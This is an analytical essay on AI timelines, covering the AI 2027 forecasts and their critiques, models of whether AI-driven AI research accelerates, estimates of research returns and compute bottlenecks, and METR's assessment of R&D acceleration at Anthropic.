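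| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland set a threshold eighty times as high as Jurkovic's. The higher threshold moves the forecast date for a superhuman coder back by more than two years if growth is steadily exponential, but by less than eight months on the faster-than-exponential curve.

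titotal's main objection was that the curve fixes the answer. One could start from a horizon of a nanosecond and require a trillion years, and the curve would still deliver a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tried something similar in the published simulation, replacing the initial 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still mid-2026. The median did move out to 2035, presumably because the runs with exponential growth responded to the change. titotal also objected that the forecasters had tested no value for the shortening other than 10%, though few inputs mattered more, and had not justified that one.

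In the group's reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland conceded that their thinking about superexponential growth had been underdeveloped when they published. But he now thought the 45% probability he had given it was too low. He argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and exponential growth never reaches one. He also argued that long tasks rely mainly on general skills such as planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less new ability than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

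titotal had anticipated some of this and thought it more likely that long tasks were harder to learn. An amateur with a tutorial can often manage a week's job, but a year's job needs someone with years of experience, and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects for an AI to train on.

Lifland is right that the line must bend upwards somewhere if AI is ever to outdo people at tasks of every length, but that doesn't show that it was already bending at 15 minutes or that 10% is the right figure. The nanosecond example is a little unfair, since nobody would choose this curve for an AI that started there. But it does show that the superexponential forecast depended mostly on the choice of curve and the initial doubling time, and very little on where AI stood in 2025.

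The group also accepted some corrections and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's inputs, the fixes moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the change in the median. titotal had also complained that the method reproduced past horizons poorly. The group blamed the bug and said that fixing it made the superexponential version fit past horizons much better and the exponential version fit them worse. It admitted that this was luck, because nobody had run the check before publication.

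The two sides still disagree about titotal's broader complaint that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support. The group answers that a decision such as whether to start law school depends on a timeline even if no one writes it down, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's replacement model, released in December 2025, still relied on METR's trend but related horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that AC requires, and the fitted trend gives the effective compute at which AI would reach it. The model then simulates how effective compute grows, based on the supply of chips, the number of researchers and the help they get from AI. The forecast date for AC is when simulated effective compute reaches the required level. Unlike a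 trend extrapolated over calendar time, the model gives a later date if investment slows.

The forecaster still has to choose the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo preferred a superexponential, and his inputs put AC in 2029. Switching to a pure exponential and changing nothing else gave 2034, while an exponential with the faster doubling time of about four months gave 2030. He doubted that the recent speed-up was the start of the superexponential bend predicted by theory, because other benchmarks, which nobody expects to be superexponential, had sped up too. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that a user could move AC from 2028 to 2049 by changing only the input that sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets.

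The new model's forecast for the superhuman coder is almost five years later than the old one's. About two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added one year, and the need for computing power to run experiments added another. The last year came from revised inputs, mostly because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the group expected.

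Kokotajlo found the result counterintuitive. Agentic coding, in which an AI works through a programming job by itself, had improved so much in a year that he struggled to believe AC was more than five years away. He concluded that his intuition was probably wrong and kept the model's median for his personal forecast, but widened the range. He gave a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

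### The revisions to August 2026

The table separates the model's output from the forecasters' own medians. Its first row dates the superhuman coder, and the others date AC.

| Forecast | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own median | Kokotajlo's own median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 or 2028, depending on the method | 2030 | – | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Late 2029 | Less speed-up from AI before full automation |
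| April 2026 | – | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | – | January 2030 | November 2027 | New ways to estimate what AC requires |

*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* compares the dates that different forecasters got from benchmarks and gaps, one of the April 2025 methods. Lifland's inputs gave 2028 and Jurkovic's gave 2027, while three forecasters at the company FutureSearch got a combined median of 2032. FutureSearch's forecast was 2033 after they allowed for factors outside the model, such as government intervention or trouble at the leading companies.

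Lifland began pushing back his AGI estimates well before the new model appeared. In July 2025 he moved his median from 2031 to 2033, after the corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. His median had moved much further before that, from 2060 in 2021. Kokotajlo's had stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 since late 2020.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave four reasons for moving its AC forecast earlier. It had switched to METR's new task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland had shortened his to four and a half. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he required for AC from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This last change reflects his judgement about what horizon AC requires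 rather than a new measurement. In the simple exponential above, it would bring AC forward by about six months, a third of the shift in Kokotajlo's median.

The August revision moved the medians only slightly earlier, and the ranges stayed wide. Kokotajlo's 80% range for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Their co-author Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. The AI Futures Project revised its dates again in November.

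### Coding uplift and revenue

By August the group no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, so it added two other ways of estimating the effective compute that AC requires. It had no clear idea what horizon AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people still disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve.

The method it trusts most uses coding uplift, how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates the amount above 1. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* presents a simple version with three inputs. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at five months, and the uplift at which AC arrives at 20:

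log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months

That gives a date of May 2028, counting from August 2026. The full model implies an uplift of about 32 at AC, but using that figure delays the date by less than four months, so uncertainty about the endpoint affects the forecast much less than it does with time horizons. Uncertainty about current uplift has a larger effect. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest credible value, and starting there would delay AC until spring 2030. Uplift is also harder to measure than time horizons, and Kokotajlo's inputs draw partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift, though he allowed for some bias in their answers.

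The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year's progress at the current pace. The group expects slower growth in future, five- to sevenfold a year, and guesses how much the developer will earn when AC arrives. It concedes that revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power the company devotes to customers. An older and cruder version, from December 2025, started with AI revenue of $20 billion a year and assumed it would grow 4.1-fold annually, reaching $100 trillion, close to the size of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031.

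All three methods gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo was struck by this and took it as a reason for somewhat more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Each method estimates only the effective compute that AC requires, and the same model then projects when AI will reach that level, so if the projection is wrong, all three dates are wrong. The same people also chose the inputs for every method. As the forum copy of the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges, they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs.

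### Grading AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* describes events month by month, so its authors can also check how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. They compare measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power with its predictions and combine the results into an overall pace. In April 2026 they estimated the pace at about 65% of the scenario's speed, which would bring AC in 2028. In August they estimated it at 70–90%. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast a month earlier because of this result. The August estimate left out some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the two estimates don't cover quite the same predictions.

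The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what the project had predicted by that point, though the leading companies' revenue had reached 80%. The objection is fair because AC is about useful work, which uplift measures more directly than the number of data centres does. The project says the uplift figure is low partly because it has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. It accepts that uplift is behind schedule but thinks a single pace is a poor way to express the delay.

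The authors also graded predictions that they couldn't reduce to a number. They were pleased with the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation". But the section on mid-2026 predicted that China would merge its AI projects and rush to acquire chips, and the authors saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical miss was public attention to AI, which barely changed in the survey they chose to track, although they suspect that the survey is more at fault than the prediction.

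### A forecast without time horizons

A model's form may largely determine its answer, so one useful check is to build a model with a different form. Kwa did this in about fifteen hours in February 2026. His model tracks the share of AI research and development that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows but never quite reaches 100%. It has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out time horizons, superexponential trends and research taste as a separate skill.

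Kwa assumed that this share was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and that moving it from 50% to 73% takes a 4-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute. Each further step of the same kind takes the same factor. At the middle of his ranges, getting from the starting share to 99% takes about five such steps, each needing roughly a 17-fold increase. Effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, so each step takes a little over a year and AI reaches 99% in the second half of 2031. The full model, which also accounts for slower growth in computing power after 2029, research getting harder, and help from AI itself, gives a median of late 2032.

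That is later than Kokotajlo's dates and close to those Lifland gave in December 2025, which suggests that the overall forecast does not depend on a superexponential curve. Kwa expects any reasonable model to give a date before 2036 for superhuman AI researchers, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his model, a later date requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

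But Kwa's model also assumes that each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, AI will continue to automate the same share of the remaining work. Kwa chose the model's S-shaped curve mainly because it was the simplest available. If the last tenth of the work is of a different kind from the rest, AI could stall at 90% for years, which the model would not predict. Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on the past, because AI automated so little of its own development before 2025.

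## What decides whether AI research done by AI speeds up or slows down?

People have always used tools to make better tools. Engineers design new computer chips on computers, for instance, and this has never led to runaway improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a disagreement over whether AI is different. Some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the first stage of Good's feedback loop, while others find it no more remarkable than replacing paper with spreadsheets. The answer depends on whether AI's capacity to do research grows faster than the work needed for each further improvement, which increases as the easy improvements run out.

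### The feedback equation

Economists have a standard equation for this race, which they developed to explain innovation in general. Let S stand for the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling S halves the computing power a given result takes. Then

growth rate of S = θ × L^λ × S^(−β)

L is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much a bigger workforce helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate each time S doubles.

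A fixed human staff would therefore make slower and slower progress. But suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so L rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio r = λ/β, which researchers call the returns to research effort. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

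Take β = 1 and λ = 1.2. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. Ten doublings, which make the software a thousand times better, take 5.8 times as long as the first one did. The eleventh takes a quarter as long as the first. If the doublings went on forever, their total length would still be finite:

1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + 0.66 + … = 7.7

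If the first doubling took six months, S would reach infinity in just under four years.

If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The first ten together take 20 times as long as the first alone, and the eleventh takes four times as long as the first. AI keeps improving AI indefinitely, but there is no explosion.

The infinity at 7.7 is again only a mathematical singularity. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same equation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and point out that r must eventually fall below 1. A chip can only operate so fast, however good its software is, and even a large number of researchers must solve some problems one after another. Economists have also tested such equations only on growth of a few per cent a year.

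Nobody knows how much software could improve before it reached those limits. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, a tenfold improvement would raise the growth rate by less than 60%, while a millionfold improvement would raise it sixteenfold. A forecaster who accepts that r is above 1 could therefore still expect growth to accelerate only briefly, if they think the limits are close.

Replacing L with S is also an assumption. It is exact if software improves by needing less compute to run. If the software gets smarter instead, the modeler has to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to S, but admit that the assumption is questionable. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case smarter AI would help more than the equation implies.

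### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers look for a period in which software efficiency and research effort both grew steadily. For such a period,

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

For example, if both tripled every year, r would be 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate with earlier ones by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

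| Study | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in various fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing power it takes to run a language model | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

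Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The data are also limited. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew very fast. Some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on bigger computers, so r would be lower if the stock of chips stopped growing. On the other hand, the estimates are too low in one respect, because they leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to use tools.

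Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how fast an explosion would be. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They assume the first takes four and a half months, roughly how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. After about 17 months, AI would then be progressing ten times as fast as it is today.

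The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the 17 months also depend on the difference λ − β, which determines how sharply it accelerates. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes 32 months instead of 17.

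The calculation is also conservative because it starts from today's pace, leaving out the jump a company would get from replacing a few thousand researchers with AI. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from the roughly 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's chips can generate a day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

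### Experiments need computing power

Testing an idea in AI usually requires training a model with it. The number of chips is fixed in this scenario, so twenty million researchers would have to share them for their experiments. How much the extra researchers achieve then depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the simplest that economists use,

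research output = labour^½ × computing power^½

A hundred times more labour gives ten times more output. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) model lets the economist choose how well one input replaces the other:

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = −1 they replace each other poorly. Set both inputs to 1 at the start and multiply labour by 100:

2 ÷ (1/100 + 1/1) = 1.98

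The same hundredfold increase in labour now less than doubles output, and even infinite labour would only double it, because most of the researchers would be waiting for chips.

Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas model and 0.5 in the CES example. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what an explosion requires at each value of σ, again assuming a fixed stock of chips.

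| Elasticity of substitution | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ greater than β, so r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | λ × labour's weight greater than β; with equal weights, r above 2 |
| σ below 1 | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find as software improves |

If σ is below 1, almost nothing else matters, because an explosion would require conditions under which even a fixed team of humans could cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. Even in the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, most of the evidence would rule out an explosion, since none of the central estimates of r in the previous table reaches 2.

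They then tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with chips should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should have barely changed its mix. The companies bought far more, which gave a σ estimate of 2.58. That would mean chips hardly limit an explosion.

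But Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest model. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing got cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. Better algorithms don't help in this version, because they make experiments and the biggest models more efficient by the same factor.

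Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research used a third as much as its training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Epoch estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. A different ratio would not affect the results if it were constant across companies and years, but nobody knows whether it was.

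Forecasters disagree mainly about whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Scaling laws already let researchers extrapolate from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think automated researchers could get better at it. But some of the most valuable ideas help only at scale. The gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is large when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as a company has enough training computation to use them. In that case, software progress on a fixed stock of chips would stop, however many researchers worked on it.

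Some research also takes a long time regardless of who does it. A training run can last three months or more, so a developer that trained each model from scratch could produce at most four generations a year. It might move faster by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, or by using better algorithms to shorten the run, but Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much either would help. Data could also be scarce. Models can train on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, but progress in biology may depend on real-world results, which are slower and costlier to get.

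### What if AI can't do all the research?

The feedback equation assumes that AI has taken over all of AI research. It also treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough first-year computer-science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

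An explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share of the work almost instantly, and progress is then limited by how fast people finish theirs. If only capability improves, a workforce of fixed size is spread across more and more tasks. AI never takes over every task in this model, but the share left to people can shrink fast enough that it doesn't stop the acceleration.

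Tadepalli gives each requirement its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. The estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table above, based on growth of about 2.5-fold a year in the efficiency of AI models and about 2.4-fold in research staff at the leading companies. He calculated r for capability from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives an r of 3.45, so capability seems to be growing much faster than an explosion requires, while efficiency is only just growing fast enough.

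He then varied all the inputs within the published ranges, and both requirements held in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates and the data are too noisy to support a precise figure. His more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The growth rate of efficiency accounted for almost half of the uncertainty about an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

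The capability estimate is less certain than the figure 3.45 suggests. It assumes that the mix of long and short tasks in AI research resembles the mix in METR's tests, and that each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining work. The last tasks may be harder to automate than this implies, as in Kwa's model. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. If computing power is a bottleneck, an explosion is less likely than his simulations suggest.

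### Models of take-off

Yudkowsky raised much the same question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), before there was any data on AI doing research. He asked how much more intelligent a mind could become by using its intelligence to improve itself, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment. One of his main pieces of evidence was human evolution. Natural selection kept favouring larger and better brains in our ancestors, so the benefits of more intelligence can't have diminished very steeply. He thought the history of computer chips was a poor guide, because the engineers' brains stayed the same while the chips improved.

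The evidence from evolution suggests that more intelligence is useful, which corresponds to a high return on better researchers. It doesn't show how hard better algorithms are to find, so it barely constrains β. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have settled the matter, and he wanted each side to write down its assumptions as growth curves that others could test against history. He considered timing a distraction, but his median date for the explosion was around 2035, and his colleague Carl Shulman's was around 2080.

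Tom Davidson's 2023 model followed AI as it automated a growing share of tasks. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. The 2025 model he built with Houlden starts once AI has automated AI research and holds the number of chips fixed. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in one year, but only about 20% likely that more than ten years of progress would.

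In 2026 Davidson, Houlden and two economists extended the analysis to several feedback loops at once. AI can improve chips as well as software, and the money it earns can pay for more of both. A loop too weak to cause an acceleration by itself can still contribute to one when combined with others. So if r is below 1 for software, software alone can't cause an explosion, but software and hardware together still could. A loop that runs through chip factories would be slower, because factories take years to build.

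*AI 2027*'s *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) started from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimated how long humans would need to reach each later milestone without help from AI or any increase in training computation. It then estimated how many times faster software progress would go with AI's help, and simulated the calendar time. Between the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and superintelligence, it placed a "superintelligent AI researcher", which is vastly better at AI research than the best human.

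| Milestone | Time for humans alone from the previous milestone (80% range) | Speed-up from AI once reached | Median date (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | – | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5–10), with a 15% chance of no wait at all | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 – March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 – 2034) |
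| Artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 – after 2100) |

A rough calculation reproduces the first step. The speed-up rises from 5 to 25 during that step, so 11 is a reasonable average, and four years of human work at 11 times the speed takes a little over four months.

In the table, as in the feedback equation, AI speeds up research while ideas get harder to find. Each stage would take humans about five times as long as the one before, but the speed-up grows five- to tenfold from one milestone to the next, enough to offset most or all of the extra difficulty. If it only doubled each time, every stage would take longer than the last. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly the speed-up grows, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say they relied substantially on intuition. Their range for superintelligence is appropriately wide, from three months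 to more than seventy years after the superhuman coder. Four forecasters at FutureSearch gave a combined median of about six and a half months for the time from the superhuman coder to SAR, almost twice as long as in the table.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because researchers also spend time waiting for experiments, discussing the results and deciding what to try next. If a team changed nothing else about how it worked, research would go five times faster only if coding had previously taken up 81% of its time. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the team to adapt, for example by concentrating its chips on the most promising projects when it no longer has to wait for code. Their forecast therefore accounts for compute bottlenecks, but only through their guesses about the speed-up.

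### The case from diminishing returns

Naam is among the best-known critics of such forecasts. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, he argues that each gain in AI's abilities should speed up research less than the one before, and that faster progress will take exponentially more computing power and money. He also sees no sign yet that progress has accelerated, though METR's report on Anthropic disputes this.

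Every model discussed here already includes diminishing returns, either as β or as a growing amount of human work, so they don't settle the question. The outcome depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, and the estimates of r are inconclusive. Naam's point about computing power is stronger. More AI researchers can do the extra thinking, but they can't immediately supply extra chips or money, so if σ is below 1, his objection to an explosion driven by software alone holds. He has also argued that swarms of AI agents achieve less than many people believe. If so, λ is low, and adding automated researchers would speed up progress less than the optimistic models predict.

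Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas studied what AI companies pay for progress and found that progress is accelerating, but each unit of it costs more than the last. It also reports that their model suggests ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is good evidence that β is above 0, but Davidson and most others on the opposite side already assume this. The rising cost may also partly reflect the choice of unit. If they measured progress on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where each extra point takes roughly 15% more effective compute, each point would cost more than the last even if growth were steadily exponential.

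Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite, again according to Noahpinion's summary. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems in about three years. He argues that in both fields an AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and that much of the work is persisting and connecting ideas from different areas. He expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it would think ten times faster and never stop.

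But a mathematician can check a proof without training a large model. In the equal-weights example, 50 times as much labour produces seven times as much research in the Cobb-Douglas model and still less than twice as much in the CES model. Patel's comparison is most convincing for improvements that an AI can test with little compute, such as making existing code run faster.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to determine whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies r by two other quantities:

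r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better software) > 1

They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity is about 6.5, so each point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. To keep the loop going, a model that is one point better must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

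Cunningham and colleagues compared this requirement with a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI coding tools had no clearly measurable benefit. That works out to productivity growth of about 9% a point, short of the 15% that the loop needs. At 15% a point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period.

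That conclusion depends heavily on r. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall from 15% to 8%, and 9% would be enough. That would not be safe evidence that an explosion has begun, because Ho and Whitfill counted only people as research effort and the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

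Chan and colleagues cite this work and agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. Their paper carries unusual weight because more than twenty researchers signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. When the paper appeared on 28 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they had written in a personal capacity. Chan and colleagues don't predict an explosion, and they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. But they consider it strong enough for governments to act on now, by requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and by preparing ways to slow the process down. The list of signatories shows that people who run leading laboratories take the possibility seriously,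 but it adds no evidence to the estimates of r, which come from the same few studies.

Even if AI passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training a model much more than others, which could produce growth spurts. If two processes each use half of a company's computing power and AI cuts what one of them needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles, but further progress depends on the other process. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that. The acceleration could also remain narrow if AI became superhuman at optimising algorithms and other tasks with checkable answers but improved no faster at work where good data are scarce.

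## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Cunningham and colleagues relied on a staff survey to judge whether the loop sustains itself, because AI companies publish little about how fast their own research goes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, provided better evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was now the main reason. Some forecasters responded by moving their dates sharply earlier. But Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence before publication, so those forecasters were relying largely on METR's judgment.

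### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw test results for models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three of these, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Anthropic had offered one team member a job, which the person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

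The central measurement is METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, according to METR, the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it.

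METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate from the index also varies with the method of analysis, from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its scores may be the better guide.

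METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic still needs people to run the process and is some way from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which would remove that need.

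METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next twelve months, such as limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments, and found no significant bottleneck. But it isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, according to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

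### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still list what was missing, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster and worsen the risks that worry METR. He also says the information is commercially sensitive.

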